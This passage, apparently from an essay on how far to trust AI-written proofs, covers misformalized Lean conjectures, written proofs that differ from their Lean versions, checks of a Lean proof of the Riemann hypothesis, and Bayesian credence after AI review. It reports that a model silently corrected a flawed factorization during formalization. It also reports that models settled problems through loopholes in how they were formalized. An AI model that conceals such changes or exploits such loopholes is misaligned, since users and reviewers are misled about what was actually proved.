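OEIS Open has several examples of misformalized conjectures. One conjecture was that a sequence is defined for every positive n. The Lean version also allowed n = 0, and a model used that case to refute it for about a dollar. Contributor Antti Karttunen objected that the disproof of another conjecture, about sequence A379240, was "certainly false" because an AI had confused two other sequences, A376418 and A129251. Adamczewski agreed that both were misformalizations. A geometric conjecture about sequence A383466 had the opposite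 problem, since the Lean version followed from the way its terms were defined.

In the n = 0 case, a second model received the Lean proof and the original encyclopedia entry, and its task was to rewrite the proof in ordinary language. It flagged that 0 isn't positive and that the argument didn't refute the real conjecture. Comparing the two versions of the statement was enough to expose the error, but the benchmark still counted the result as a disproof. A contributor suggested a separate category for such cases.

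The best measurements of how often misformalization happens come from a Google DeepMind project that maintains 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, even though people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition. Sometimes the error is in the original problem. Several people tried to formalize Erdős Problem 978 before anyone realized that the original question needed extra conditions.

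The project's developers also audited 100 statements that were not open problems and found that at least 14 did not match their sources:

- Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard to prove.
- Four could not be proved as written.
- Three were weaker than intended.

Only the last three could lead someone to credit a model with a theorem it hadn't proved. If a test also lets models prove the negation, the four that can't be proved might also lead to false disproofs.

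The misformalization rate can be much higher among conjectures that AI has settled, because misformalization often makes a problem easier. Suppose misformalization has made 30 of 1,000 conjectures trivial, and a model settles those 30 and 10% of the rest. Then 30 of its 127 results, or 24%, are about the wrong statement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition. By contrast, a person reviewed all 44 OEIS results that Tsoukalas and colleagues obtained and found no misformalizations, though a sample that small is compatible with a rate of up to about 6.6%.

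Long definitions make errors harder to spot. Xena reports that formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, readers would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. As of November, Xena's Kevin Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

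Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is its proof. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition included extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still provable, so a proof can't rule out every mistake.

A reader should also check that the Lean file is about the paper's main theorem. By Buzzard's count, around 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release had code that didn't state that theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

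### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Even a correct formal proof of the right theorem may not verify the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to turn the argument into Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model corrected the factorization without saying so and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

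In a second example, the written proof was correct but the Lean version used a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. They also found that the paper and the Lean files give different bounds and proofs for a quantity involving pressure.

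The difference in derivatives seems harmless. The written argument leads to a sum over pairs of whole numbers whose terms shrink like 1/r³, where r is the distance from the origin. Such a sum is finite for any exponent above 2, so the four extra derivatives appear to be enough. The Lean proof uses 1/r⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof still needs the same scrutiny as any other.

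These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often such mismatches occur. The study also includes a theorem that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops). The theorem concerns the hardest conceivable texts, and an ordinary paper may be much easier to translate.

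Translating a proof into Lean can also improve the written version. GPT-5.6 Sol took eight days to formalize nearly all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). The attempt exposed gaps in two cases that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes a sixty-page argument that its author rebuilt in Lean on a reviewer's advice. The Lean version established the theorem only under a hypothesis that the sixty pages did not prove.

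### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November has 17 million lines, but the statement in Mathlib is short. With the conditions in a different order and slightly different notation, it is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

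Without the condition excluding −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0. That condition uses k + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition that s is not 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, whereas Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib assigns ζ(1) a nonzero value, so this condition makes no difference. The real part of s is a real number, so 1/2 means one half and isn't rounded down to 0.

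Readers must still check that riemannZeta is Riemann's function, but they can do so without studying its definition. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. Familiar objects such as ζ usually have many known properties like these, which makes a wrong definition easy to detect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, also described the statement publicly well before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

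Alpöge's release included similar theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Their statements were new, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of the theorems consider only zeros whose real part is strictly above 0. Some Dirichlet L-functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, and a statement that included those zeros would have been false. For example, ζ(s) × (1 − 2⁻ˢ) has infinitely many of them, which come from its second factor.

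Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran most of the technical checks within hours. The table shows the main results from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Check | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms used | Only the three standard ones |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Accepted |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
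| Check the whole proof with con-leche | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Check every file with lean4lean | Accepted, five files only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

An older version of con-leche stopped without a verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The newer version did.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They had put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The final checks used this export, which contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could have interfered with the checks. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) later reproduced the verification on a different type of processor.

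J. L. Nielsen objected that some conditions inside the proof were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds with an independent build of the files and an audit of their dependencies. A trivially true condition inside a proof can't make a false theorem provable. A lemma that assumes such a condition assumes nothing extra, and if a lemma only proves one, the rest of the proof has to work without its help. The objection would matter if the condition appeared in the final statement, but that statement uses only definitions from Mathlib.

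Much of the original proof was unnecessary. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which compares three versions, cites a proposal to remove 28,169 files that did little more than pass on results from other files, and to merge 93,601 others into 20,258. A version with only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both checked it. At 500 lines a day, a person would need about five months to read it, compared with 93 years for the original. The shorter version adds little to our confidence that the hypothesis is true, but people could realistically read it.

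### Proofs that nobody has read

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process. They read it, explain it to one another and use it in their own work, finding errors along the way. DeMillo and colleagues were criticizing formal proofs that computer programs are correct, which they expected to be too long and boring for anyone to treat this way. Their argument seems to apply even more strongly to a proof with 17 million lines.

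But the social process sometimes fails to reach a verdict. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, which he recalls took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

The certification of the Riemann hypothesis was also partly a social process, though people examined the statement and the software rather than the argument. We can trust the checkers largely because many people have used them, tried to break them and fixed the bugs they found. So DeMillo and colleagues were right that belief depends on a community, but the community doesn't have to read every proof.

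The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that a proof must be intelligible, which rules out a file nobody can follow. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, has a different objection. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He wants mathematicians to follow Descartes and doubt a claim until they have convinced themselves. A Lean certificate doesn't provide the experience of seeing why a claim is true, which Friedman illustrates with an example from the mathematician David Bessis: anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't.

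Friedman's description is accurate, but it also fits much of ordinary mathematics. Most people who use the classification of finite simple groups have never read the thousands of pages that prove it. With Lean, people can at least test the authority they rely on. Sutherland says anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can recheck the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under four minutes.

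Another reply is that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and a proof can provide one without the other. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* argues that mathematicians can now start from a verified theorem and ask why a particular device in Alpöge's proof works, and whether it would help with other problems. Someone who only wants to use the theorem, for example to bound the number of primes up to a million, doesn't need to wait for the answers.

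This reply doesn't fully answer De Toffoli and Duede, but the remaining disagreement is mostly about what should count as a "proof". A more practical worry is that people may miss out on understanding. Tao (2025) points out that mathematicians learn from comparing strategies and from failed attempts, and that some of what they learn shapes how they present the finished proof. If an AI system finds the proof first, fewer people may do that work.

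The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that a much shorter formal proof and a version in ordinary mathematical language appeared within about two weeks. The hundreds of less famous theorems in OpenAI's October release may never get that much attention, and some of their proofs may only ever be checked by a machine.

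## How much to trust a result that is not fully verified

More than half of the problems in OpenAI's October release came without a complete Lean proof. Anyone using one of those results must decide how much to trust an informal proof that perhaps only another AI system has reviewed. Bayes' rule can turn what we know about a proof's origin and reviews into a credence, but that credence is only as reliable as the probabilities we use to calculate it.

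### Two reviews of one proof

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of an AI system's informal proofs are correct, and that a reviewer passes 95% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the reviewer passes 285 of the 300 correct ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. A proof that passes therefore has a 67% chance (285/425) of being correct.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates examines the proofs that passed. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the second passes about 271 of the 285 correct proofs and 28 of the 140 wrong ones, and the chance that a proof passed by both is correct rises to 91%. If the second always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 67%.

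To add more evidence, it is easier to use odds, the chance that the proof is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. They start at 3/7, and each independent pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75:

3/7 × 4.75 ≈ 2.04 (67%), and 2.04 × 4.75 ≈ 9.7 (91%).

A rejection counts for more than a pass. It multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 0.05/0.80, so if the second reviewer rejects the proof, the credence falls from 67% to 11%. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes a habit that fits this in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated.

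### The same calculation with measured rates

Researchers have measured some of these numbers, but not all of them for any one system. Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems suggest that about 9% of its proofs were correct before its reviewer filtered them, if every proof the reviewer rejected was wrong. The reviewer passed at least 22% of the wrong proofs, close to the invented figure of 20%. In First Proof's June round, half of the answers that looked complete were correct. The GPT-5.5 reviewer in QED probably passed less than 3% of wrong proofs. The table combines these figures and assumes that every reviewer passes 95% of correct proofs.

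| Share of proofs that are correct | After one pass | After two independent passes | After two passes, if the second reviewer overlooks 70% of the errors the first overlooked | After one pass by a reviewer that passes only 3% of wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 32% | 69% | 39% | 76% |
| 30% | 67% | 91% | 73% | 93% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% | 87% | 97% |

One strict reviewer is worth slightly more than two ordinary ones, even if the ordinary ones are fully independent. But a reviewer that catches 97% of the errors in one set of proofs may do worse on a set with subtler errors, so we can't safely combine the base rate from one project with a reviewer's catch rate from another. Idrissi adds that a system may perform differently after an update or on another subject, and he wants independent audits to continue even for systems with a good record.

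The table also counts a proof as correct even if it answers the wrong question. Only 13 of Aletheia's 63 correct proofs answered the question as intended. If that ratio applied to our example, the 67% after one pass would fall to 14%.

### Testing the lemmas

A reader who can't follow a whole proof can often test its lemmas on a computer. Suppose 60% of wrong proofs contain a false lemma that we can test, and a test finds a counterexample to such a lemma 80% of the time. A wrong proof then passes with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, while a correct proof always passes if the program has no bugs. Passing multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 1/0.52, which raises our confidence from 67% to 80%, or from 91% to 95%. If only 10% of wrong proofs had a testable false lemma, 67% would rise to just 69%.

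Tests work best on explicit formulas. Suppose a lemma says that (a + b)(a² − ab + b²) equals a³ − b³. Setting a and b to 1 gives 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so the lemma has a sign error. Nearly any other values would have exposed it too. Two different polynomials in x of degree 10 agree at no more than ten values of x. If we pick x at random from the first million whole numbers, a false identity between two such polynomials therefore passes with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

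Other false lemmas are much harder to catch this way. On Problem 5 of First Proof's June round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro applied a theorem at every point, although it holds only at almost every point. Testing random points would practically never have revealed an exception. A lemma about all sufficiently large numbers may fail only for numbers too large for any computer to check, as the pattern in the prime counts does. If every lemma is true but one doesn't follow from the others as the proof claims, testing them separately won't reveal the error.

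Testing is most useful when several similar AI reviewers have already approved a proof. A program that evaluates both sides of a formula isn't affected by how persuasively the proof is written, so it may catch an error that all the reviewers missed. The first claim to test should be one described as standard but left unproved, since many of First Proof's failing answers went wrong at such a claim. If the model that wrote the proof also wrote the test, someone should check that the program tests the lemma as stated and not an easier version.

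### When we can bound the error

Random testing can sometimes give near-certainty with a guaranteed limit on the error. The Miller–Rabin test, which dates from the 1970s, does this for prime numbers. For a number such as 91, where n − 1 is twice an odd number, it works as follows:

1. Pick a whole number a at random from 1 to n − 1.
2. Raise a to the power (n − 1)/2 and find the remainder on division by n.
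3. If the remainder is neither 1 nor n − 1, then n is certainly composite. Otherwise n passes this round.

With n = 91 and a = 2, the remainder is 57, so 91 is composite. With a = 9, the remainder is 1, so 91 passes even though it is 7 × 13. Of the 90 possible values of a, 18 are misleading in this way. (Other numbers may need a few extra squarings in step 2.) Michael Rabin proved that for any odd composite number above 9, at most a quarter of the choices are misleading. Such a number therefore passes 20 random rounds with probability at most 1 in 4²⁰, about one in a trillion.

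The base rate still matters. About 1 in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime, so if we pick such a number at random and it passes ten rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 1 in 3,000, not 1 in 4¹⁰. After 20 rounds, the chance is less than 1 in 3 billion.

Don Fallis has argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject probabilistic evidence while they accept long informal proofs, which are more likely to be wrong. Kenny Easwaran replied that readers can judge a proof from the text alone, but readers of a probabilistic argument have to trust that its author chose the test values at random. For example, someone could pass off 91 as prime by reporting only the result for a = 9. Easwaran's objection explains why journals treat proofs and probabilistic arguments differently, but readers can avoid relying on the author's choices by rerunning the test with new random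 values.

Rabin's error limit for his primality test is proven for every composite number, and fresh random choices make the rounds independent. AI reviewers provide no such guarantee, because their error rates are estimated from past proofs and asking the same model twenty times doesn't provide twenty independent reviews.

In 1993 Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician then at Temple University, predicted that mathematicians would come to accept near-certainty and put a price on the rest. His article *Theorems for a Price* imagines a future abstract announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, and that $10 billion would settle it completely. He was thinking of his own work on identities, where enough checked cases amount to a proof. For example, both sides of

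1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (n(n + 1)/2)²

are polynomials in n of degree 4, and two such polynomials are identical if they agree at five values. Checking n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore proves the formula for every n. For a complicated identity, the full calculation might cost too much, and Zeilberger expected people to settle for part of it.

George Andrews, an expert on such identities, objected in 1994 that Zeilberger had no evidence for his prediction. Andrews challenged him to produce an identity that his computer had discovered, that mattered outside the study of identities, and that was too complicated for Zeilberger's algorithm to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is also a poor example, because no known finite number of cases would settle it, so the 0.99999 would depend on where we assume a counterexample would be.

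Zeilberger's prices look more realistic now. Adamczewski's tests on the encyclopedia conjectures include the cost of each result, and Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures with a limit of $50. But that rate is for the whole list. Nobody could have quoted a price for a particular conjecture in advance, and we still don't know the price for most of those that stayed open.

### How much credence each use requires

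Suppose relying on a result brings a gain G if it is true and a loss L if it is false. Relying on it pays, on average, if the credence in it is above

L / (L + G).

Someone choosing what to work on needs very little confidence that a result is correct. If reading an AI-written proof would waste a week if the proof is wrong and save ten weeks if it is right, the proof is worth reading when its chance of being correct is above 1/11, or about 9%. An unreviewed proof with a 30% chance of being correct easily qualifies. But the gain from reading a proof may also be too small to justify the time. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, reports that most people he has talked to are in no rush to read OpenAI's October papers, which doesn't mean they think the papers are wrong.

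Mathematicians can build on an unproved statement with almost any level of confidence in it, as long as they state it as an assumption. DeMillo and Lipton point out in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that a theorem of the form "if A, then B" stays valid whether or not A is true. But the theorem may become useless if A turns out to be false. After OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, theorems that relied on it to rule out fast algorithms were still true but no longer ruled any out. Mathematicians should therefore have some confidence in an assumption before they spend a year on a theorem that depends on it.

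The danger comes when someone treats a conditional result as if it were unconditional. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for what accumulates when an unchecked claim becomes a premise for another claim. Under its scheme, an accountable person must either resolve the debt or explicitly accept it at certain points in a project. Accepting the debt makes the risk visible but doesn't reduce it. If a paper depends on five independent results that each have a 91% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is only about 62%. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) similarly asks interested researchers to digest the AI-written solutions it offers before building on them.

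This risk could grow as AI systems improve. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a warning by Tanswell and Berg against uncritical trust in AI-written mathematics, especially as it becomes more reliable. If 95% of proofs were correct, a proof that passed our reviewer would be correct with 98.9% probability, and many readers would stop checking. If someone relied on 50 such proofs, there would still be a 42% chance that at least one was wrong.

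Publishing a result as a theorem requires more confidence, because other people will use it without stating it as an assumption. If the harm from a false theorem is 20 times the benefit of a true one, the threshold for publishing is about 95% confidence. Most mathematicians also want something besides high confidence. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper about AI-guided proofs, holds that authors must be able to explain, defend and correct their results. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a program has verified the proof. Alpöge's original 17 million lines might not have met that standard, although they gave better grounds for believing the theorem than most refereed papers do. Tao's rule is a reasonable test of whether people understand a result, but not of whether it is true.

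Cryptography has the highest threshold, since a single flaw can expose millions of users and attackers look for flaws. Phillip Rogaway published the encryption method OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and it later became an international standard. The proof contained an error, and in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a way to forge messages in OCB2. If the loss from relying on a wrong security proof is a million times the gain from relying on a correct one, the threshold is 99.9999%.

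More AI reviews can't raise our credence that high. Suppose 1% of the wrong proofs in our example contain an error that no reviewer of this kind notices. Then the credence can't rise above 98%, however many reviewers approve. A machine-checked proof can justify a much higher credence, but only in the statement it proves. That statement is typically conditional, such as that a system is secure if factoring large numbers is hard, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

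### What mathematicians find convincing

In practice, few mathematicians calculate a threshold. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments for a 2014 paper. The mathematicians said they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. They also said they rely on the reputation of the author and the journal, and try out steps of a proof on specific examples, which is an informal version of testing lemmas. They described refereeing as substantially different from reading a published proof.

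These habits work reasonably well when a referee has already checked the paper, but badly for a proof posted straight from a model, because each reader may assume that someone else has checked it. The survey relies on self-reports, which may not match what people actually do.

In a separate experiment reported in 2013, Weber found that mathematicians were more persuaded by checked cases when the property was rare among whole numbers. This agrees with Bayes' rule, since a rare property is unlikely to hold in every checked case by chance. But mathematicians can agree on such principles and still disagree about particular arguments. The 109 mathematicians who judged the short proof about the integral of 1/x split roughly three to one over whether it was valid, so an author can't assume that all readers share one standard of proof.

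### Labels for unproved work

In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work as such. They worried about results from string theory, and about mathematicians who announced theorems without complete proofs. Once a famous person has claimed a theorem, nobody else gets much credit for proving it, so the gap may never be filled and newcomers don't know what they can rely on. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to write "conjecture" or "predict" where a proof is incomplete, and a large share of the credit to go to whoever supplies the proof.

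They cited William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example, and he replied in 1994. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes his objection that dividing mathematicians into those who speculate and those who prove "perpetuates the myth" that progress is measured in theorems. "What we are producing is human understanding," Thurston wrote. He had learned this from his early work on foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved theorems so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject within a couple of years, although plenty remained to be done.

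Another weakness of the proposed rule, which reserves most of the credit for the proof, is that the proof can be the easy part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which to express it.

Jaffe and Quinn's advice about labels is still good, and AI makes it more useful. A reader of an AI-written paper needs to know which steps a program has verified, which a person has read and which only a model has reviewed. Thurston's objection concerns explanation, which labels don't provide. The October release resembles his work on foliations in that hundreds of results arrived at once with little explanation, and a Lean certificate for every result would not have supplied one. Thurston did not object to formal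 proof itself. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected computer programs to help people write formally correct proofs "in not too many years" and called the project very worthwhile.

### Proposals from 2026

Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures matters here because unreported failed attempts can make an approval much weaker evidence. Suppose a model can solve 30% of problems, writes only wrong proofs for the others, and gets up to ten attempts to satisfy our first reviewer. It will almost always get a proof approved for a problem it can solve. For a problem it can't solve, there is an 89% chance, as calculated earlier, that at least one of ten wrong proofs will pass. Approval then raises the credence from 30% to only 32%, compared with 67% when the model gets a single attempt.

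Collas similarly asks how many attempts OpenAI made to get the ten results it released in August at about $2,000 each. He would also ask any company that announces a result whether the complete argument is public, who chose the problem and its wording, who checked the result independently, and whom readers can contact. The August papers came with Lean proofs, but he complains that they name nobody who can answer for them. The number of attempts is hard to define, however. When 10,000 agents share partial results, as they did on the Navier–Stokes problem, a company could truthfully report one attempt or thousands.

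The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks authors to disclose the tools and computing resources they used and to take sole responsibility for correctness. It recommends that professional bodies hold AI-assisted results to stricter standards, for example by requiring a human description of the central argument, formal verification "when appropriate", or a cross-check of theory against computation. It also insists that press releases can't replace peer review.

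In *The Leiden Declaration*, David Bachman objects that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. The working group's practical advice also doesn't mention failed attempts, and it leaves open when formal verification is appropriate. The thresholds above suggest that it is appropriate when an error would have very serious consequences or when nobody is likely to read the proof.

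Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, wants proofs to be checked in public. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) presents a website where people post AI-written proofs and others find and repair gaps, point out earlier work or certify that a proof seems correct. Trombetti himself has posted proofs of claims about open problems in group theory without checking them in full. His reply to those who would put everything in Lean instead is that a formally correct proof may still be one that nobody can teach or reuse.

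The harder objection is that there may not be enough readers. Tao wants to shift prestige from finding proofs to checking and explaining them, but *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) counters that checking a flood of AI-written papers doesn't sound prestigious. An unread proof is hard to tell apart from one that has survived scrutiny, because neither has any reported errors. If there is a 10% chance that a competent person has read a posted proof, and such a reader would find an error 80% of the time, the absence of complaints raises our credence that the proof is correct from 30% to only 32%. If a competent person has certainly read it, our credence rises to 68%. A site like ProofForum should therefore record who has read each proof, including readers who found nothing wrong.

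In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn of MIT (2026) argues that mathematicians should value a solution mainly for the insight it provides, and that an impenetrable one is "barely progress at all". He is less concerned with whether AI-written proofs are correct. "Technical debt" is a software term for the later work that a hasty solution creates. Cohn finds that AI systems often produce messy, poorly motivated solutions that may be correct but are miserable to read, and that the community gives little credit to those who clean them up.

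András Juhász of Oxford takes a different view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Idrissi, who shares many of Cohn's values, also thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if its proof explains nothing.

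According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Gowers considers the machines' proofs badly written but not unreadable, and doubts that the bad writing will last. He worries more that the social structures that help mathematicians digest proofs will disappear. Those structures still worked for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts that, three days after the Lean community certified the proof, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration to produce a version that people can read.
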